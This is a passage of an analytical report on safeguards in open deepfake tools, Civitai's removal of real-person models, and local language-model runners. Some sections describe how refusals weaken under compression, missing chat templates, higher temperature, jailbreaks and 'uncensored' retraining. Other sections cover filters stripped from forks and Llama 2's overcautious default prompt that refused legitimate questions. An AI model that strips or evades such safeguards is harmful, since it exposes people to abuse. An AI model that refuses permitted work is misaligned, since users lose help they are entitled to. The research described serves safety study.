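iperov's arguments would have been familiar to Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*. They had interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source deepfake project, which they do not name. The project's leaders gave permission and helped write the invitation, which one of them posted in its chat server. Nine interviews took place mostly by video call and two by text chat, and the spoken ones lasted between 30 and 93 minutes. The researchers also watched discussions in the chat rooms and on GitHub. They then sorted the transcripts by theme.

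All eleven participants were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. They included programmers, moderators, hobbyists and people who made deepfakes professionally. Widder and colleagues chose the project because it had taken a public stand on ethics, so its members had probably thought about misuse more than most. The researchers caution that how people describe their conduct in interviews may differ from how they behave, and that other open-source communities could be quite different.

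The project had no nudity filter. Its leaders had discussed one, along with a watermark to identify the videos as fakes, but decided against restrictions. Instead, a public statement said that the software was not for inappropriate content or for changing faces without consent, and the leaders banned anyone who asked for help with pornography. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one explained. The developers of Faceswap published a similar statement, reproduced in Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, calling themselves "very troubled" by unethical uses of their program.

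This approach can't stop a user who works alone or lies about their purpose. The leaders also didn't always act on what they knew. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography with the software, but tried not to read those details because the reports were useful for fixing bugs.

Several participants put the responsibility on users. One said that blaming the project would be like blaming the makers of paint and canvas, and others compared it to Photoshop. The disclaimers in roop and ReActor also put responsibility on users, in more legal language. roop's developers tell users to get consent from the people whose faces they use, label the results as deepfakes and obey local law, and add that they "aren't liable for user actions". The disclaimer in the new ReActor goes further, in that anyone who uses the software agrees not to break the law, harm anyone,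 spread misinformation or target vulnerable people.

Such a disclaimer shows honest users what the maintainer considers acceptable but does nothing to stop dishonest ones. The person in the video was never party to the agreement, and neither roop nor ReActor gives that person a way to find out who made the video.

### Software freedom and the easily removed filter

Widder and colleagues found that, besides the idea that a tool is neutral, two beliefs shaped what participants thought they could do about misuse. One came from the free software movement, whose "Freedom 0" is the right to run a program for any purpose. The project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which grants that right and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to grant it too. One leader said, "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that."

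Participants concluded that a filter would be pointless because anyone who disliked it could edit the open code and "just rip it out again". One leader thought a filter could make things worse, since users would move to a fork with neither the filter nor the moderators who banned people for asking about pornography.

The maintainers had more choice under the GPL than they believed. It allows other people to remove a filter, but it doesn't forbid the maintainers from including one. The leader who complained of having no control had also helped to choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, however, changing it would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors, so the choice of licence was close to permanent.

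FaceFusion's developers had more freedom to change their licence. In 2023 the project used the permissive MIT licence, in Ruhs's name. Its README now displays a badge for OpenRAIL-AS, one of a family of licences with use restrictions. Changing a licence is much easier for a project that starts with one main author and few contributors.

The leader's prediction about forks was half right. People did make versions of roop and FaceFusion without a compulsory filter, and at least one was advertised that way. But not all users left the filtered program. FaceFusion still had its nudity classifier at version 3.3.0, and the owner of one online copy publicly defended the filter.

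One of the eleven participants had foreseen this. He said that people who wanted to make abusive pornography were "not very into" how the software worked, so a restriction would stop many of them and leave only the very good programmers. The UK AI Security Institute later made the same argument for removable filters. But once a good programmer publishes an unfiltered version, the filter's effect depends on how easily other people can find that version, and GitHub has some control over that.

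### Was it inevitable?

The other belief was that deepfake software would spread regardless of what the project did. The original face-swapping code had been circulating since an anonymous Reddit user posted it, and competing programs already existed. "This genie's out of the bottle," one participant said. Another recalled that when GitHub took down a program used by music pirates, copies appeared all over the place.

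Other developers kept working on roop's code in forks after its author quit. A different face-swap project, VisoMaster Fusion (version 3.4.1), was still releasing new versions on GitHub in 2026.

InsightFace released inswapper, the underlying face-swapping model, but according to FaceFusion it held back higher-resolution versions for ethical reasons. It also tried to limit copying. Hugging Face's *Access to this model has been disabled* records that the site blocked an unofficial copy at the original author's request. FaceFusion's developers then added a feature to work around the low resolution, and their version 3.3.0 files include several face-swapping models whose names suggest twice inswapper's resolution. Gourieff welcomed ReSwapper, an independent project to replace inswapper, but acknowledged that the original still produced the best likeness. InsightFace's restraint probably caused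 some delay, but other developers began building workarounds and replacements.

Some participants had taken comfort in the skill, patience and expensive hardware needed to make a convincing deepfake, which they thought would put off many people with bad intentions. About a year after the study came out, roop lowered that barrier by needing only one picture and no training, though its installation instructions still discouraged beginners. ReActor's ComfyUI add-on then lowered it further, since people could install it by searching for its name and clicking a button.

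But if face-swapping software will exist regardless, pressure can still change what a particular program does when a newcomer opens it. ReActor has a nudity detector because GitHub disabled the version without a compulsory one. Even the project that Widder and colleagues studied changed its conduct after Google removed it from search results and GitHub put its page behind a login. Its leaders wrote public statements, deleted pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had required before it would lift the login requirement.

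The leaders felt singled out, because a rival's GitHub page linked directly to a pornographic website and used that site's forums for technical support without apparent penalty. The description fits DeepFaceLab. In an appendix, Widder and colleagues advised platforms to publish clear policies on how people use the software they host, and to enforce those policies consistently. GitHub's rule came two years later, and the request to iperov concerned nearly the same arrangement the leaders had complained about.

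Coraline Ada Ehmke, who gave a talk on the study, asks whether justifications like inevitability are "comforting fictions". The belief that the technology as a whole will inevitably spread has held up rather well. MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off and it lost data, and 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* quotes a notice on the site ruling out a relaunch. Yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that one of the best-known undressing websites had 1.98 million visits that October, more than double its monthly average from the previous December to May. Visitors with a photo and an internet connection can use it without a GitHub account, a graphics card or a forum to teach them.

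## Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai is a website where people share image models, mostly user-made fine-tunes and LoRAs. It is a host, like GitHub, but it also runs many of the models on its site for visitors, who pay in a virtual currency called Buzz. That income depends on card processors, which handle card payments for businesses. In May 2025, while trying to satisfy such companies, Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people.

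Justin Maier founded Civitai in 2022. By November 2023 it had 3 million registered users and an investment from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Wikipedia article *Civitai*.

### Files and generated images

Someone can use a LoRA of an actress by downloading the file and running it at home, or by typing a description into Civitai's generator. Civitai can refuse requests to the generator, but after a download it controls only the page that advertised the file.

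Civitai's old policy forbade showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", but *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that this rule applied only to what visitors could see on the site, such as example images. Uploaders could publish a model of a real person without that person's consent as long as the images advertising it followed the rule.

The generator had stricter rules. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that in late 2023 Civitai began blocking requests that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. OctoML, whose servers made the images, added its own filter, which a Civitai community manager called "very conservative" and expected to block harmless pictures. OctoML later stopped working with Civitai.

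Neither filter affected people who had already downloaded the files. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how they combined models off the site to make pornography of real people. Civitai had also let users offer bounties, paid in Buzz, for the best model of a chosen style or person, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. Many of the bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, nearly all women, and at least one was for a model of a private person.

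### Counting the models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted these models in two ways. The larger count covered every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader. An initial check had found that models with this tag were almost always photorealistic models of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, four in five of which were LoRAs, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022.

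"Celebrity" was a loose term. More than a thousand of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Half of the 2,804 people who uploaded the models uploaded only one, and one user uploaded 975. Tips for all the models came to roughly $1,500 in Buzz, so tips can't have been much of an incentive.

For the second count, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They dropped little-used models and unmodified copies of the originals, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. They found 2,081 models of identifiable people, 1,884 of them on Civitai. About 96% depicted women, judging by the names. Among the 100 most downloaded models in the larger count, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

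Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. Real people were the subject of 29% of the Flux models in the second count, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion models.

The study can't show how people used the models. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they looked for signs of sexual intent in tags and descriptions. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Since Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, uploaders had good reason to avoid such words, and the share meant for pornography may be much higher than the tags suggest.

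The larger count also relies on uploaders using the "Celebrity" tag correctly. Neither count includes models that people kept to themselves, and the second may include some models twice because they were on both sites. Hugging Face gives downloads for the past month and Civitai gives lifetime totals, so the two sites' download figures aren't directly comparable. Downloads also don't measure the number of victims or images, because somebody may download a model and never open it, or use it to make thousands of images.

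### The spring of 2025

Civitai (2025) said in October 2025 that payment processors had told it that January to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. It tried smaller concessions instead. In March it began scanning images made with its generator, and in April it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped users from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

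On 20 May Civitai announced that its card processor would stop serving it on the 23rd, but the processor left a day early. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) attributes the decision to payment companies that consider AI image sites high-risk, especially if they allow users' sexual content, "even when it's legal and moderated". The announcement doesn't name the processor. Civitai had introduced Paddle as its payment provider the previous August (*Paddle*, 2024), but Paddle may not have been the processor that left in May.

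Civitai banned depictions of real people on 22 May. Its *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says Civitai had to finish the work that week. The ban covered both celebrities and private individuals, and applied to innocent pictures as well as suggestive ones. It also covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. Uploaders would have a short time to retrieve their files before Civitai deleted them.

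### Two more restrictions and a second site

Civitai blocked British visitors from 25 July 2025. It said it lacked the resources for the age checks and other duties required by the UK's new online safety law, according to *Civitai exits the UK*, a forum post by the user Rawlins.

At the end of July, Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit images. In 2022, the company had said users could easily adjust its image filter. Civitai responded to the ban by withdrawing Stability AI's core models from the generator (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

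Meanwhile Civitai was selling Buzz through gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying it fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In August Civitai opened Civitai Green, a version of the site without sexual content, and in October it made Green a separate site with its own currency and card payments through Stripe. It also stopped people from spending free Buzz on sexual images, which it called essential for bringing card payments back.

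Civitai promised in the same announcement that its main site would stay "freedom-first", which "hasn't changed and won't change". Six months later, in April 2026, it moved all mature content off the main site to a new address, civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency, but Sogni is a competitor trying to win over Civitai's users.

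### The rules in late 2026

The two sites now have separate terms of service. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Civitai's changelogs, shows that the generator on civitai.com blocks requests for mature images. On civitai.red, users can make and post sexual content, but not if it involves drugs, non-consent, or incest between human or humanoid characters. In October 2026 Civitai added violence against minors to the prohibitions on both sites.

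Since early November, a model can have different titles, descriptions and cover pictures on civitai.com and civitai.red, but both listings offer the same files. Civitai checks the civitai.com listing for mature content. Like the old policy on real people, this rule applies to how a page presents a model, not to what the model can do on a user's own computer.

The ban on real people covers the files too, and no changelog from August to 20 November 2026 reports any change to it. But one safeguard that might have helped enforce it has become weaker. Users can train LoRAs on Civitai's servers, and the captions they write for their training pictures could contain a real person's name. In October, Civitai stopped checking those captions. It now checks only the trigger word, which users later type to call up what the LoRA has learned.

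### Where the banned files went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This is consistent with the Oxford count. At the end of 2024, uploaders were adding almost 2,400 models tagged "Celebrity" a month. At that rate, the total would have reached about 46,000 by May, and some models of real people lacked the tag.

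During the period Civitai gave uploaders to retrieve their work, other people could copy it too. Users organised an archiving effort on the chat service Discord and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it shows. Other copies may be on smaller hosts or people's own computers, where they are much harder to count.

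A site called Civarchive helps people find deleted models, though it stores no model files itself. TechTactician explains that the site identifies each model by its hash and links to any remaining copies, so a file can disappear from Civitai and still be easy to find.

In July 2025 Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai, disabled its feature for importing models from Civitai and "temporarily" restricted pornography and models of celebrities (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, 2025). In a statement that 404 Media quotes, Tensor.Art said that the dispute over real people on Civitai had affected it through the import feature, and cited "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations".

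### Did the payment companies decide?

There is fairly good evidence that payment companies caused Civitai's ban on models of real people. Civitai had defended these models at length and kept them through about eighteen months of critical reporting. It then removed them within days, to meet a deadline that it said came from its search for a new payment processor. Tensor.Art gave much the same reason seven weeks later.

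Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. But that act concerns intimate images, and the EU's AI Act mainly requires companies to label synthetic media. Neither would have forced Civitai to delete non-sexual images of real people. The laws may still have influenced the payment companies, which have their own legal risks.

Nearly all of this account comes from Civitai, which had an interest in blaming others for an unpopular decision. If Sogni is right that civitai.red takes only cryptocurrency, card companies have little direct control over that site. In that case, Civitai could have allowed depictions of real people there again if payments had been the only obstacle, but the changelogs don't mention it doing so. Civitai may now have its own reasons for keeping the ban, or it may be protecting card payments on its other site.

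The processors had less success with sexual content. By Civitai's account, they wanted all of it gone, and Civitai gave up more than half of its Buzz customers rather than agree. It later moved the content to another address instead of deleting it. Civitai's earlier concessions had also failed to satisfy the processor that left in May. Card companies could make sexual content expensive for Civitai to keep, but Civitai still decided whether to keep it. They had no evident part in Civitai's withdrawal from the UK or the removal of Stability AI's models from its generator.

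The payment companies' influence came from sales of Buzz and memberships, which pay for the generator and help pay for hosting. They had no control over the files from those 14.9 million downloads. Someone who already had a model of an actress could keep using it in AUTOMATIC1111 or ComfyUI, neither of which filters nudity by default. People could also train new models. Hawkins and colleagues found uploaders who had trained a model on as few as 20 pictures of a person, and a tutorial that gave the training time as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

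The ban removed a large, searchable catalogue with previews and a button for generating pictures immediately. As with GitHub's rule on deepfake software, this probably matters most to casual users. It is unknown whether the ban reduced abuse, and the Oxford data end five months too early to show it.

### The objection to private censors

Many people who want fewer deepfakes are still uneasy about how this ban happened, because a few payment companies can cut off a lawful business without a hearing. Civitai didn't name the processors behind the January ultimatum or the one that left in May, so users couldn't tell from its announcements whom to complain to. Civitai's own moderators are easier to hold to account. Since August 2026 they have told users which rule a removed item broke, and users can appeal through a form on the site.

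This kind of pressure is also imprecise. As Civitai describes it, the January ultimatum did not distinguish between a fake nude of a schoolteacher and a drawing of two invented adults. The ban on depicting real people made no exception for satire or for people who had trained a model on their own face. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent that might let some of these models return. Hawkins and colleagues had similarly proposed that hosts require evidence of consent before publishing a model of a person. Such a rule would have protected the women in their data and allowed far more lawful work.

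But the earlier arrangement was hardly more accountable to those women. Neither Civitai nor its uploaders asked them before a model was posted. They could ask Civitai to remove a model only after they had found it, and by then hundreds of strangers might have downloaded it.

Civitai responded to the dispute in October 2025 by announcing plans for software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site, each with its own rules, so that no payment company or government could shut them all down. The people running each version would decide whether to allow models of real people.

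## Programs that run language models at home

Stable Diffusion had no refusal training, so its users had only whatever filter the front-end supplied. Language models usually have refusal training stored in their weights, so even the simplest home program includes it. But how often a model refuses also depends on how heavily its weights were compressed, how the program formats the conversation and which instructions come first. If someone installs a guard model, it can catch some of what the main model lets through.

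### Five programs

Georgi Gerganov began llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors instead of expensive graphics cards (Lee, Li and Widder, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, 2026). *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of the traces these programs leave for investigators, finds llama.cpp at the core of almost every tool for running models locally. Ollama adds a registry from which people download models by name, and LM Studio adds a desktop window. Open WebUI, a general chat page, and SillyTavern, an interface for role-play with fictional characters, usually rely on another program, such as Ollama, to run the model.

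| Program | Where the models come from | Who writes the system prompt | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Hugging Face or the user's own files | The user, or the software that calls llama.cpp | None |
| Ollama | Its own registry, Hugging Face or the user's own files | The packager, if anyone; the user can replace it | None |
| LM Studio | Mainly Hugging Face | The user | None |
| Open WebUI | The program it connects to | The user or whoever runs the server | None, but it accepts plug-ins |
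| SillyTavern | The program or online service it connects to | SillyTavern supplies one for role-play; the user can replace it | None of its own |

SillyTavern's standard system prompt is an instruction to write a character's next reply in a fictional chat. Open WebUI's plug-ins let people add their own steps between the user and the model. *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes a counselling chatbot that uses such plug-ins, and someone could also use one to add a guard model.

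### What a packager can leave out

Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* documents the short text file that tells Ollama how to run a model. The file must name the weights. Everything else is optional, including the system prompt, chat template, sampling settings and licence. The format has no instruction for attaching a guard model.

The licence field seems to exist because developers' terms required it. An early copy of the documentation on ptr.moe says that some models must come with a licence agreement, and gives Llama 2's distribution clause as the example. A packager can still leave the field empty.

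A packager who does the minimum therefore passes on the refusal training and little else, without having decided against anything.

A missing chat template can be hard to notice because the model may still answer. Developers train a chat model on conversations in one particular format, which llama.cpp and LM Studio normally read from the model file. According to Ollama's template guide, a model imported without a template gets the user's text word for word, without the markers that a chat model needs. The input then no longer looks like the conversations in which the model learned to refuse.

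*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026), which tested ways to repair models that harmful fine-tuning had made unsafe, gives some idea of how much the format can matter. With one existing repair method on Llama 2, 3.1% of attacks still succeeded when the repair used the same template as the fine-tuning, and 46.3% succeeded when it used a different one. Because the test was of repairs, these figures don't predict what happens when a packager forgets a template.

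A template can also carry safety instructions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) is mainly about malicious templates, but it also reports a test of a protective template on one model from each of several families. A safety-oriented template and system prompt together raised refusals of malicious requests by 12.5% on average, and no model refused any of the harmless test requests.

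Sampling settings control how randomly the program picks each next word. The main one is temperature, which Ollama sets to 0.8 if the packager specifies nothing. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two models and found that attacks generally succeeded more often at higher temperatures. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), success rose sharply above 0.8, Ollama's default. Ordinary requests may be less sensitive to temperature. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a remedy that a program could apply without changing the model. The program first generates the answer without randomness. If that answer begins as a refusal, the user gets it. Otherwise, the program starts again with normal sampling.

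### What compression does to refusals

Packagers compress models to fit them on home computers, not to weaken them. A 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of only sixteen values. People usually check that the copy still writes well, but assume it still refuses the same requests as the original.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 builds of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The builds included llama.cpp's own formats at several sizes and two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar gave each build the same harmful requests and the same tests of writing quality. An AI judge labelled the answers, and a second AI judge rechecked 11,470 of them and agreed on about 90%. The largest changes in refusals, by the first judge's labels, were:

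| Compression | Builds | Largest change in refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, 8-bit | 4 | 2.6 |
| llama.cpp, 6-bit | 6 | 1.8 |
| llama.cpp, 5-bit | 6 | 2.7 |
| llama.cpp, 4-bit | 6 | 2.7 |
| llama.cpp, 3-bit | 6 | 8.2 |
| llama.cpp, 2-bit | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 |

On another of the study's measures, the worst case was a GPTQ build of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. Someone who tested only the quality of its writing would have approved it. The results were better for llama.cpp's formats, which the five programs mostly run, though Kadadekar rejected one of the six 4-bit llama.cpp builds after further checks.

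Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and their compressed copies on the same prompts. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and a 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at spotting harm.

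Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. Kaya gave it 562 harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer, to see whether it would continue. According to an AI judge, harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in the 4-bit copy. Based on Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The third model showed no significant change on either test.

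To find out why, Kaya changed the weights at random by the same amount as compression does. The random changes moved refusals up or down by a few points and averaged out near zero. When Kaya scaled the real rounding errors up or down, the effect scaled almost in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, and two copies of the same size can behave differently. llama.cpp's common 4-bit format did not shift refusals in Llama or Qwen2.5, which is consistent with Kadadekar's results.

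Kaya's 8-bit copies had about the same refusal rates as the originals, but the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. So a user who sees a compressed model answer one question that the original refused learns very little about the model.

Other studies also found effects that varied by model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) found this after testing 24 combinations on four benchmarks, with some human checks. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) used XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. Across all its models, the refusal rate rose only from 18.6% at full precision to 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose 22.4 points for one very small Qwen model and fell 15.2 points for a slightly larger one.

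Users can also compress the cache, the model's working memory of the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gave 320 harmful requests to several models. Llama 3.1 8B normally refused 65.3% of them. It refused 65.0% with a 4-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache.

These experiments mostly used small models, and compression may damage larger ones less. But people who run very large models at home have more reason to compress heavily. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 GB as the minimum for Z.ai's model, and Unsloth's guide to running it includes a 1-bit version.

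### Llama 2's cautious system prompt

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its example code put a system prompt before every conversation unless the user supplied another. The prompt told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to avoid harmful, unethical, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. On 7 August, less than three weeks later, Meta recommended removing it as the default. Users had complained that the model refused questions it should have answered, and Meta attributed these false refusals to overly broad instructions to be cautious. Meta kept the prompt as an optional example.

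Meta left the refusal training in place, so Llama 2 still declined many requests even without the prompt. Software that had copied the July code would have kept the prompt until somebody removed it there too.

Later research supports Meta's explanation. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that changing the system prompt alone could substantially raise or lower refusals, and that prompts stressing safety made false refusals worse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that a system prompt mostly changes how ready a model is to refuse anything, and has less effect on how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The instructions in that study range from a vague "Be safety-first when responding" to detailed ones that tell the model to ask a question if the user's intent is unclear.

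System prompts can still help against harmful requests that a model has to piece together from scattered information. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested three models on such requests, and a system prompt asking them to consider the harm of the combined information made all three safer. The prompt's effect on refusals of 100 harmless but sensitive questions varied by model.

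### What OpenAI left to others

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI told businesses to build some protections themselves and gave developers more specific guidance. It said they should use the chat format it trained the model on, which it called critical for getting the best results, and that they can set limits in the system prompt. It also said they should not show users the model's reasoning without first filtering, moderating or summarising it, because OpenAI deliberately left the reasoning unrestricted and it may contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies.

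Home programs handle the template fairly well, since it usually comes with the packaged model. The system prompt contains no limits unless the packager or user writes some. Ollama and Open WebUI can both show a model's reasoning unedited. This matters less at home than in a company's product, because the person reading the reasoning is often the one who installed the model.

Even a well-written system prompt is a weaker safeguard on gpt-oss than on OpenAI's hosted models. In one test, the system prompt told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user tried to make it say the words anyway. The hosted o4-mini withheld the phrase 92% of the time, the larger gpt-oss model 78%, and the smaller one 64%. The smaller model needs only 16 GB of memory, so it is the version most people could run at home.

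Compression is less of a concern with gpt-oss. OpenAI did the later stages of training, including refusal training, with most of the weights in a 4-bit format, so the official files are already small.

### Guard models in practice

OpenAI released its separate guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, later in 2025, without any rules about what to block. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares several guard models, and the researchers had to write their own policy to test gpt-oss-safeguard. *FinVault* (2026) is a set of safety tests for AI agents in finance, for which the researchers supplied a policy with six categories, such as fraud and exposure of private data. For each case, gpt-oss-safeguard returned its reasoning, a verdict of safe or unsafe, and a list of the rules broken.

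The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has almost exactly as many parameters as the smaller gpt-oss, so a computer that can barely run one probably can't hold both in memory. Many other guard models are smaller, but *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that they have 1 to 9 billion parameters and need a graphics card for usable speed. A home user would have to find a guard model, possibly write a policy, connect the model, and accept slower replies, in order to restrict the answers they get from their own computer. A parent setting up a shared family machine might go to that trouble, but most people presumably won't.

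Tse and colleagues recommend that developers release a safety classifier alongside the weights, but releasing it doesn't add it to the software people use to run the model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was better at finding security flaws than planned. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is stored in the weights. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* gives one-line commands for running a repackaged copy of the model in llama.cpp or Ollama, none of which starts a screening system or a monitor.

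Reflection, an American company, emphasised safeguards in the weights when it released its first open-weight model in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and sensitive personal data from the training text, followed by refusal training on direct requests, jailbreaks and tasks with tools. In Reflection's own tests, the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection also promised to release open-source tools and safety tests for developers to use and build on, whereas OpenAI told businesses that they would need to add protections. Every download of Reflection's model includes the refusal training, but someone still has to add the tools to a program.

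Beam's training involved the same trade-off as Llama 2's prompt. One stage raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but lowered answers to harmless ones by 10.5%, and a later stage reversed much of both changes. Reflection could adjust the balance through training before release, but a packager who adds a cautious system prompt has no later training stage to correct it.

### Should these programs stay neutral?

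The maintainers of a general-purpose program can make a good case for leaving moderation out. The aim of llama.cpp was to "bring ideas from the cloud to the device, in the hands of users", as quoted by Lee and colleagues. The same program serves nurses, novelists and security researchers, and a filter that suits one of them would hinder another. If the maintainers bundled a guard model, they would have to write a policy for all of these users. The guard model would also slow the program down, and anyone who objected could remove it. GitHub accepted a similar argument when it exempted general-purpose tools from its deepfake rule.

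Critics can reply that these programs already make choices for their users. Ollama chooses the default temperature, decides what a model's package can contain, and runs a catalogue. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* names Hugging Face and Ollama as the main registries for repackaged copies of uncensored models. Ollama's own library has long included one called llama2-uncensored, which people download by name like any other model, and in August 2023 the company published a blog post comparing the model's answers with those of the ordinary Llama 2. A company that promotes a model is not neutral about it, though in this case the promotion may have helped people who were tired of false refusals.

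Lee and colleagues studied 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted up to March 2026, and argue more broadly that control has moved to whoever handles converting, downloading and loading models. llama.cpp's founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the company that hosts many of the model files also employs the people who maintain the main program for running them. Individual volunteers wrote about 65% of the accepted changes in the project's early months, but only about 30% by 2026.

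The critics are right that defaults are choices, but that doesn't mean every program should filter what people read on their own computers. Some safeguards involve no judgement about content. A program can require a chat template, display the licence, offer the developer's recommended system prompt, and steer newcomers away from 2-bit copies. None of these measures would stop a novelist from writing about a murder. A guard model is harder to justify as a default at home because somebody has to decide what it blocks.

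*Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives developers the main responsibility for building safeguards into open-weight models, though it says no organisation can deal with misuse alone. Packagers also depend on developers to tell them which safeguards a model has. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded models from 2025 and found that six mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Information on other safeguards was sparse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes adding a "safety card" to each model's page, stating which model it was derived from, where its safety training came from and how the model did in safety tests.

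## Language models with refusals removed, and the people who repackage them

Refusal training can be removed from an open-weight model. In a May 2023 essay, Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, explained how he had made four "uncensored" versions of existing chat models and why he thought such models should exist. His essay already contains most of the arguments people now have about these models. In late 2025, a new program automated the removal of refusal training.

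In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gave four reasons for making uncensored models. First, most open chat models of the time had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so he thought they had picked up American popular culture and a progressive bias. He believed every country, party and religion deserved its own model. Second, refusals got in the way of lawful uses, such as writing a novel with murderers, erotic role-play or satisfying curiosity. Third, he appealed to ownership, writing, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Fourth, people who wanted to build their own rules into a model needed to start with one that didn't already have someone else's.

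Hartford conceded that it was "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, he wanted whoever runs a service to decide what it refuses, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each set their own rules. He asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal and published it. Its main objection was the risk of misuse. Hartford granted that both sides had a point but judged his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

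### Dolphin

Later in 2023, Hartford announced a family of uncensored models in *Dolphin*. The project began as an attempt to reproduce Microsoft's Orca model. Hartford doubted that Microsoft would release Orca's training data. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that also invested in Civitai, paid for the computing. Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project.

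Hartford thanked Tom Jobbins, known online as TheBloke, for "quantizing and amplifying", meaning compressing and spreading the models. In *Dolphin 2.2 70B*, a repackaged copy of one of these models, TheBloke, too, acknowledged a grant from Andreessen Horowitz, so the firm was supporting both the person who made Dolphin and a person who repackaged it.

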